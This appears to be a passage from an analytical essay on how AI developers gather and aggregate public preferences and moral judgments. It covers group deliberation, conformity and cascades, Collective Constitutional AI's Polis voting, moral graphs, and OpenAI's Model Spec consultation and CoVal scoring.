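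Many small groups found common ground, but the crowd as a whole stayed as divided as before or became slightly more so. The standard deviation of private ratings, a measure of how spread out they are, rose from 3.4 to 3.7 in the AI case and also rose in two of the other three Buenos Aires cases.

The participants were audience members at TED conferences, which host popular talks, and they had two minutes per case. The researchers didn't choose who would be a confident moderate, so groups with one may have differed in other ways. Nobody can tell whether the discussions brought people closer to the right answer, as the Eiffel Tower discussions did.

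### Learning what other people do

People in a discussion hear each other's reasons and also learn how many of them hold each view. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, isolated one kind of social information by telling people how common a behaviour was, with no discussion. In six studies, they described everyday acts to 2,671 participants and told them that either 20% or 80% of the people present were doing them. In five of the studies, participants rated each act before and after learning the figure. The table gives the average changes, in standard deviations, for undesirable acts such as stealing a colleague's lunch.

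| What participants rated | Change when 80% did it | Change when 20% did it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether other people approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral other people think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How moral they themselves think it is | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How likely they would be to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

People changed their beliefs about other people's opinions a lot but hardly changed their own moral judgments. A company that asks raters "What would most people find appropriate?" should therefore expect different answers if it first tells them how others voted. Answers to "What do you find appropriate?" seem less likely to change, at least when raters see only a number.

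The study by Deutchman and colleagues does not show whether judgments are easier to shift than preferences, because participants only rated behaviour and never said what they enjoyed. Some of the behaviours were personal preferences, such as wearing socks with sandals. Participants' own moral judgments depended more on how common a behaviour was when it concerned fairness or convention than when it was a personal preference. Acts that harmed someone did not differ from personal preferences in this respect.

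People may yield more to a group in front of them than to a percentage showing how others answered. Participants in *When Group Influence Is More or Less Likely* (2019) often matched the rest of their group's moral judgment even when it went against a widely shared norm. They did so more on ambiguous issues, and they generally came to agree in private too. If people can sincerely adopt a mistaken view this way, a company can't rule out conformity just by collecting the second round of answers in private.

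### Discussions about how AI should behave

In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on AI chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, majorities accepted chatbots that behave like humans or use past conversations, as long as users know about it. In a 2024 forum, people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey answered questions about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. They were open to agents that remember earlier conversations, as long as there was transparency and user control.

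"Chatbots may imitate humans if users know" is a judgment about a rule. A participant could have reached it by thinking about lonely or gullible users, or could want such a chatbot for herself. Either way, the condition "if users know" is information that raters could not add by choosing between two responses.

AI can also mediate the discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's common ground, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule then used the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Members criticised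 the winning statement in writing, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample gave similar results.

The mediator combines discussion with voting. People give reasons in their opinions and criticisms, but the system chooses among statements by predicting which ones people will prefer. Members may like a statement because it captures what they have in common, or because it is vague enough for everyone to read their own view into it. They never talked to one another directly, and the system didn't check their facts, so a group that shared a false belief about medicine could end up with a well-written statement of it. A company that used such a system to write rules for its assistant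 would still need to check whether people who had agreed on the wording also judged particular responses the same way.

### When discussion makes answers worse

Groups sometimes become more extreme as they talk, which psychologists call group polarisation. In Navajas and colleagues' Buenos Aires debates, the group's average rating moved away from the middle of the scale 41.1% of the time and toward it 42.5% of the time. Moves toward the middle were larger, averaging 1.49 points compared with 1.11 for moves away. A group can become more extreme even when it follows its most moderate member. For example, if three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3, but if the person at 9 persuades the other two, the average rises to 9.

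According to List, researchers have found polarisation mainly in groups whose members already agree, and deliberative polls reduce the risk by mixing people at random. Polarised opinions can still be single-peaked, so a group's opinions can become better structured for a vote even as they move further apart.

When people discuss a judgment, they may be right to end up with a more extreme view. If Daniel and Priya have independent evidence that a response is dangerous, and each alone would be 60% sure, together they should be 69% sure. If they both heard the same rumour, they should stay at 60%. No similar calculation can justify a shift in preferences, such as when two people who mildly dislike a joke talk each other into hating it.

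The effect of discussion may also depend on how a group sees its disagreement. *The Dark Side of Morality* argues that there are initial reasons to treat moral discussion as negotiation rather than as the discovery of a truth, because the latter might increase polarisation. People who think they have discovered the truth may regard their opponents as simply wrong. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, calling a question a judgment could make discussion of it more polarising.

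Speaking in turn creates another danger. Suppose 101 raters announce in order whether a response breaks a rule, and each has a 60% chance of forming the right impression on her own. If the first two agree, the third should follow them even if her own impression differs, because two impressions outweigh one. The fourth learns nothing from the third's answer, so she should follow the first two as well, and so should everyone after her. This is called a cascade. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out, and the next two raters are in the same position as the first two.

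Both members of any given pair are right with probability 0.36 and both are wrong with probability 0.16, so the cascade reaches the right verdict 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 69% of the time. A private vote among the same 101 people would be right about 98% of the time. Although everyone in the cascade reasoned sensibly, the company lost nearly all the information the later speakers had. It could avoid this by having everyone write down an answer before anyone speaks.

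A confident speaker can have a similar effect. Her influence improves a group's judgment only if her confidence reflects knowledge, and people can be bad at telling whether it does. Crowdworkers, for example, missed errors in AI responses that sounded authoritative. Moderators in deliberative polls try to stop anyone from dominating. Confident people with moderate views pose a less obvious danger, because they help groups agree but may be wrong.

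People can also mislead one another on purpose. List uses models of juries that share evidence before voting to explain when people have a reason to do this. No juror gains by lying if all of them would reach the same verdict after seeing all the evidence, but some may gain if jurors require different levels of certainty to convict.

Suppose Daniel, Priya and Marta each have a separate piece of evidence about whether a request is dangerous. They discuss their evidence and then vote, and an assistant refuses the request only if all three vote to refuse. Daniel and Priya would refuse only if all three pieces suggest danger, while Marta would refuse if even one does. What Marta reports can affect the result only when both of the others have found danger. In that case she wants a refusal whatever her own evidence suggests, so she has a reason to report danger even if she found none. Although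 all three are making judgments, their different attitudes to risk undermine the exchange of facts. Majority voting after the discussion gives people less reason to lie under some conditions, and requiring unanimity is especially bad in this respect.

Finally, a group that has talked may still face the doctrinal paradox, but in the carbon monoxide alarm case, checking the manufacturer's manual should remove it. Priya voted against refusal because she thought the manual explains the steps. If the three raters find the steps there, they should all agree that the information is public, and the assistant should answer. If the steps aren't there, Priya should join Daniel in voting to refuse.

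The conflict between the group's reasons and its verdict would remain if its members found the steps in a manual that costs £300 and disagreed about whether that counts as easy to find. They would agree on the facts, but their votes would be split as before, and the company would still have to choose between the reasons and the verdict. Discussion would have resolved the factual disagreement but left one about what the rule means, which the company could settle by rewriting the rule.

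### Matching the procedure to the question

Judgments do benefit more than preferences from an exchange of reasons, as the common view holds. But discussion rarely produces unanimity, so the company should usually still take a vote afterwards. It should also protect the independence of people's judgments, which makes the vote informative.

The view is less accurate about preferences, as the gains in the deliberative polls show. Miller also concludes that discussion tends to make policy preferences single-peaked, and adds that after talking, a group may be able to choose its decision rule to suit the issue. The view holds best for plain tastes, such as which of two jokes is funnier, where discussion takes time and may just spread the taste of whoever talks most.

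| What the company asks | What discussion can add | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which response do you enjoy more? | Very little | Count them, or let users choose |
| Which policy do you prefer, all things considered? | Facts, other people's interests, a shared view of the issue | Vote, with the middle position as a natural compromise |
| Does this response break the rule? | Evidence, and unclear wording brought to light | Separate small groups, then private votes |
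| What should the rule be? | Reasons and objections | A vote that people accept as fair, with the reasons published |

None of these studies asked the same people both what they liked and what they judged appropriate, before and after the same discussion. The claim that discussion changes judgments more than it changes preferences is therefore based on comparisons between different people who answered different questions about different subjects.

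A company could test this by showing several hundred people the novelist's two responses and asking each person both questions, in random order. A third of them would then discuss the case in small groups, a third would read the facts that such groups usually bring up, and a third would do something unrelated. Everyone would then answer both questions again in private. If the discussion groups changed their judgments more than the readers did, the exchange of reasons or the social pressure would have had an effect beyond that of the facts. If they also came to like flattery less, discussion would have changed the tastes the company was trying to measure.

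## Public consultations on AI behaviour and the questions they asked

Developers have also asked members of the public to help decide how an assistant should behave. Meta's forums on AI chatbots centred on discussion, but in three other exercises, held between 2023 and 2025, people worked mostly alone. In one, they said whether they agreed that an AI should do something. In another, they chose the wiser of two values, and in the third, they ranked actual responses.

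### Votes on statements about what an AI should do

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in decisions about technology, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements and add their own. The statements were proposed rules, typically of the form "The AI should…". Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so the average participant voted on only a few dozen.

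Polis sorts voters into groups by their voting patterns, and here it found two. The researchers favoured statements that did well in both, using a measure called group-aware consensus. For each group, Polis estimates the share that agrees:

share = (votes to agree + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The added numbers keep a few early votes from looking unanimous. If three people have voted and all agree, the share is 4/5 instead of 1. Polis then multiplies the groups' shares together.

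If one group has 750 members and the other has 250, a statement that 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one support has 75% support overall, but its consensus score is only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A statement that 60% of each group supports scores 0.36 and ranks higher. This scoring makes it hard for a large group to impose a rule that a smaller one opposes. Statements about whether an AI should put the common good or individual liberty first split the two groups and were dropped. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is still broadly right to call the process a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants choose govern everyone.

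The researchers then had to turn the surviving statements into a constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on designing and testing constitutions, notes that they grouped and rewrote the statements by hand. According to Huang and colleagues, four people did this together. Constitutional AI needs principles that a model can use to choose between two responses, so a rule such as "The AI should not insult people" has to become something like "Choose the response that insults people least." The voters had approved a ban on insults, but under the rewritten principle the model still chooses an insulting response when both options are insulting.

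About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. Both models did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and religion. Anthropic treated that model as research and didn't replace Claude with it, but in 2024 it added a principle on disability rights from this exercise to the constitution for Claude 3.

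These results show that a public constitution needn't make a model worse. But *C3AI* points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle, so it isn't clear that each voter's rule changed the model's behaviour.

### Whether "should" expresses a judgment

*Collective Constitutional AI* describes its method as putting "public preferences" into a constitution, but a participant who agrees that an AI should do something seems to be making a judgment. The votes alone aren't enough to tell which description is right.

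People often use "should" to say what they want. Someone can complain that "these biscuits should have more ginger in them" without meaning that the baker made an error. If Marta agrees that "The AI should have a sense of humour", she may mean only that she'd enjoy the jokes. If she agrees that "The AI should not help people forge prescriptions", she is almost certainly making a judgment, since she would say the same even if the user wanted a forged prescription. Other statements could express either a preference or a judgment. For example, one voter might support "The AI should give short answers" as a matter of taste, and another because mistakes are harder to spot in long answers.

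Polis treats these votes alike. Group-aware consensus can be defended for either kind, but for different reasons. If the votes are judgments, agreement between groups that usually disagree is better evidence than agreement within one group, because the groups are less likely to share a bias. If they are preferences, the measure protects a smaller group from having a rule imposed on it. The two defences can lead to different conclusions when one group knows more than the other. Suppose people who use screen readers know that a certain layout makes responses unusable, and most other voters have never thought about it. A low score among the others is then weak evidence against a rule on layout. The company should find out what the screen-reader users know, which would be unnecessary if the statement were about a favourite greeting.

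Statement-by-statement voting also never requires voters to say what they would give up when two statements they agree with conflict, whichever kind of answer it collects. Nearly everyone can agree that an AI should be honest and that it should be kind, and the company still won't know which response the AI should give the novelist.

A company could find out how people read "should" by showing each voter one of three statements at random: "I would like the AI to give short answers", "The AI should give short answers", or "It would be a mistake for the AI to give long answers, even to people who like them." If support for the "should" version matched the first and was far above the third, most voters were probably saying what they wanted. Each voter would still answer quickly, and the company would learn which statements it needed to ask about again.

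### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to avoid the ambiguity by asking about values, which they distinguish from preferences, goals and norms. They define a value as what a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice. In the novelist's case, one value might direct attention to whatever would keep her writing, and another to what she is about to do with the answer.

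With funding from OpenAI, the researchers tried the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans. They used three deliberately divisive requests for advice, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Each participant talked to a chatbot about how an assistant should respond. The chatbot asked follow-up questions to find the value behind any slogans and wrote it on a card, which the participant could correct. Participants then read short stories in which someone stopped acting on one value and began acting on another, and said whether that person had become wiser.

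The answers form what the researchers call a moral graph. Each entry contains a context and two value cards, the second of which people considered wiser in that context. The graph can therefore rank one value above another for a frightened teenager but not for a politician.

To find the wisest value, one can treat the entries as links between value cards and use PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. A card's score reflects how much time someone would spend on it if they started at a random card and kept moving to cards that participants considered wiser. A card therefore gains more from beating a high-scoring card than from beating a low-scoring one. The graph can record a cycle in participants' verdicts, but the cards in a perfectly balanced cycle would still be tied.

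People who answer "Did this person become wiser?" are making a judgment, because their answer can be wrong. The method also compares values only within a context, which suits judgments because the reasons for a judgment depend on the case.

Participants can still prefer whichever card sounds nicer. A language model helped write the cards and the stories, so a well-told story might make an ordinary change of mind look like growth. Each link may also rest on only a few votes. Even if 7 out of 10 people call a move wise, the result could be chance, since ten coin flips would produce at least 7 heads 17% of the time.

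In the trial, 89% of participants considered the final graph fair, even when their own value didn't win. The researchers also report that values from people with relevant experience often rose, such as those from women who had sought advice about abortion, although nobody had given these people extra votes. This is encouraging for anyone who wants experience to count without appointing experts. It doesn't show that the winning values were right, because only other participants judged which values were wiser. The fairness rating is evidence that people would accept the outcome, which matters if their answers were judgments and matters more if they were preferences.

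The trial produced a graph but not a trained assistant. Klingefjord and colleagues propose that developers train models on such graphs because models that follow only their operators' instructions could wage wars or create addictive products on request.

### OpenAI's separate questions about the same responses

OpenAI's 2025 consultation on its Model Spec is the closest thing to a direct test of whether people's two answers match. OpenAI says that participants ranked responses by their own preference, but the data it released contain more than that. For each request, participants saw four responses and completed these steps in order:

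1. They marked any response that was unacceptable and explained why.
2. They ranked the four responses by their own personal values and preferences.
3. They ranked them again by what would be best for the world overall.
4. They said how important the request was, and whether it had a single correct answer.
5. They rated and wrote criteria for a good response.

The 1,012 participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Together they completed 18,384 assessments. OpenAI chose requests where the ideal response might be a matter of opinion.

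In one example, a user asks whether people should stop eating beef. Fourteen participants assessed the four responses. The table shows how often they put each response first, and a tie for first counts for every response in the tie.

| Response | First by own values | First for the world | Marked unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: weighs environment, health, ethics and culture | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| B: says that eating beef is a personal right | 6 | 6 | 1 |
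| C: defends beef as part of many cultures | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D: says that people should definitely stop | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Eight of the 14 gave the same ranking both times. Four only made or broke ties, and two reversed the order of at least one pair. Each ranking of four responses contains six pairs, which makes 84 pairs in all. The two rankings matched on 70 of these (83%) and had 6 (7%) in opposite orders. The other 8 were tied in one ranking but not the other.

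One of the two participants who reversed a pair liked the cultural defence of beef best but ranked it last for the world, saying it had nothing to do with giving up meat. The same participant marked D unacceptable but ranked it second for the world, above two responses they had not marked unacceptable.

The unacceptability marks show whether participants thought a response was fit to send, which neither ranking does. Of the twelve participants who ranked D last or tied for last by their own values, eight also marked it unacceptable, while four thought it was still fit to send.

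Fourteen people's answers to one request are too few to show how often the rankings agree in general. This request was also more contentious than most, since 64% of its assessments marked at least one response unacceptable, compared with about 27% across the whole dataset. OpenAI's reports focus on other comparisons, but anyone with the data could repeat the count for all 18,384 assessments.

The agreement may also overstate how closely participants' preferences follow their judgments. Participants ranked the same four responses twice within a few minutes, and one of the 14 gave the same explanation both times. They had also just decided which responses were unacceptable, which may have made them hesitate to rank those responses highly. Asking the questions in random order, or on different days, would reduce both effects.

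The wording matters more. Rankings by "personal values and preferences" are mostly all-things-considered preferences, not reports of what someone enjoys. One participant explained a personal ranking by crediting response C with showing that it isn't okay to take away large groups' heritage, which is a moral consideration. The question about the world asks for a judgment from something like the impartial standpoint that Harsanyi described. The data therefore compare two kinds of considered opinion, and we expect these to agree more often than Daniel's enjoyment of flattery agrees with his view of what an assistant should say.

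Participants disagreed about whether a user's request had a single correct answer. They said it did in 29% of assessments, and in 47% they said the correct answer depended on a person's values or culture. In the rest, they were unsure or thought it depended on something else. These judgments were about the request, not about how an assistant should respond to it. Someone can think that the ethics of eating beef depends on a person's values and also that an assistant clearly oversteps if it orders people to stop eating it.

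### From the rankings to changes in the Model Spec

People agreed about 80% of the time with the reasoning model that ranked the same responses by the Model Spec. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training included data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from a match between the Spec's text and people's preferences.

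The comparison is also between a judgment and a preference, since the model judged which response the Spec favours, while people said which they preferred by their own values. When the two differ, a participant may think the Spec is wrong, or may accept the rule and still want the other response. The rankings participants made for the world, and the responses they marked unacceptable, would have been a better match for a document about how an assistant should behave.

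OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, which was automated, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and suggested new wording, and OpenAI kept the wording that brought the model's rankings closer to the crowd's. This method suits preferences because its target is the crowd's ranking. If most participants had ranked flattery first, a rule allowing more flattery would have passed.

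In the other version, a researcher read the responses and people's explanations, proposed a change, and had a model check whether the explanations supported it, contradicted it or didn't address it. This version suits judgments better, because a proposal can fail when people's reasons don't support it. The researcher also found things the automated version missed, for example that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But this version takes a researcher's time and won't work well with many more participants.

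OpenAI's internal reviewers then weighed each proposal against safety policy and against risks that no participant could see in a single exchange. The company adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. It was less likely to adopt proposals that touched the highest-ranking rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such consultations as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". In this one, participants supplied evidence and OpenAI made the decisions. That is defensible if the rankings were preferences, which don't by themselves show what the rule should be. It is harder to defend if participants were judging the rule, because nobody asked them whether the proposed rules were right. OpenAI doubts that a process with so many automated parts is legitimate enough.

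The criteria from the last step of the form became CoVal, the dataset of scoring criteria. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). A response's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest achievable total, where

weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more weight, but not much more. If 16 people rate a criterion and their average is 4, its weight is 4 × 2 = 8. If one participant writes a criterion that nobody else sees and rates it 9, its weight is 9, so one person's strong view outweighs the milder view of 16 people. For preferences, this resembles weighting votes by what people have at stake, with the usual danger that people exaggerate. For judgments, a criterion that nobody else has checked can count for more than one that 16 people considered.

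When ratings are averaged separately for each criterion, the results can also conflict. In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, raters wanted the response to state a clear moral objection and to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone, which would be hard to do together. The problem resembles the doctrinal paradox. Hitzig and colleagues also used language models and human review to make a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria per request. The list for this request includes neither the moral objection nor the neutral tone, so it avoids the conflict but doesn't settle what tone the assistant should take.

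Before combining the criteria, the researchers removed entries that didn't follow the instructions, such as "I like this". This excluded people's likes when they stated them openly, but not when they phrased them as "The model should…".

In a follow-up with 982 participants, people preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers averaged the positions participants gave each response (the Borda count again), the scores matched about three quarters of the resulting order. The criteria thus capture a good part of what people prefer, but this doesn't show that they are the right criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that a higher score isn't always better and that no way of combining the ratings is uniquely correct.

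### More explicit instructions

A developer can tell people which kind of answer it wants. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India built the Community Alignment dataset. Their instructions included "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." Annotators were therefore meant to give their own views rather than guess at other people's. Those views could still include moral judgments, such as that a response is unfair to somebody else. The data are better suited to offering different people different responses than to setting a rule for everyone.

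*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) asked the same people for preferences and judgments. Participants first spent about ten minutes ranking four responses from CoVal. They then described the ideal response and the considerations that should govern it, and the researchers told them to think of a default assistant that serves everybody. They also used a tool that laid out the decisions behind a response. One participant realised only then that "avoiding humanizing the model was really important to me". The ranking hadn't brought out this judgment about how assistants should present themselves.

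The second task came later and involved more thought, so the extra time and the tool may have contributed as much to the new considerations as the change of question did. Still, a company that stopped after the ranking would have missed those considerations.

Some answers may be neither preferences nor judgments. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people asked about complex moral matters often have no stable view, and that developers should check for this before choosing how to combine answers. OpenAI's data contain likely examples. One of the 14 participants who assessed the responses about beef marked all four unacceptable, gave the reason "we all deserve good things", and then ranked them. Another participant, assessing responses about illegal immigrants and jobs, marked response B unacceptable but ranked it first on both lists, with an explanation that doesn't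 match the response. This person may have mixed up the letters. Any voting rule would count that first place like everyone else's, so someone at the company would have to read the explanation to notice the mismatch.
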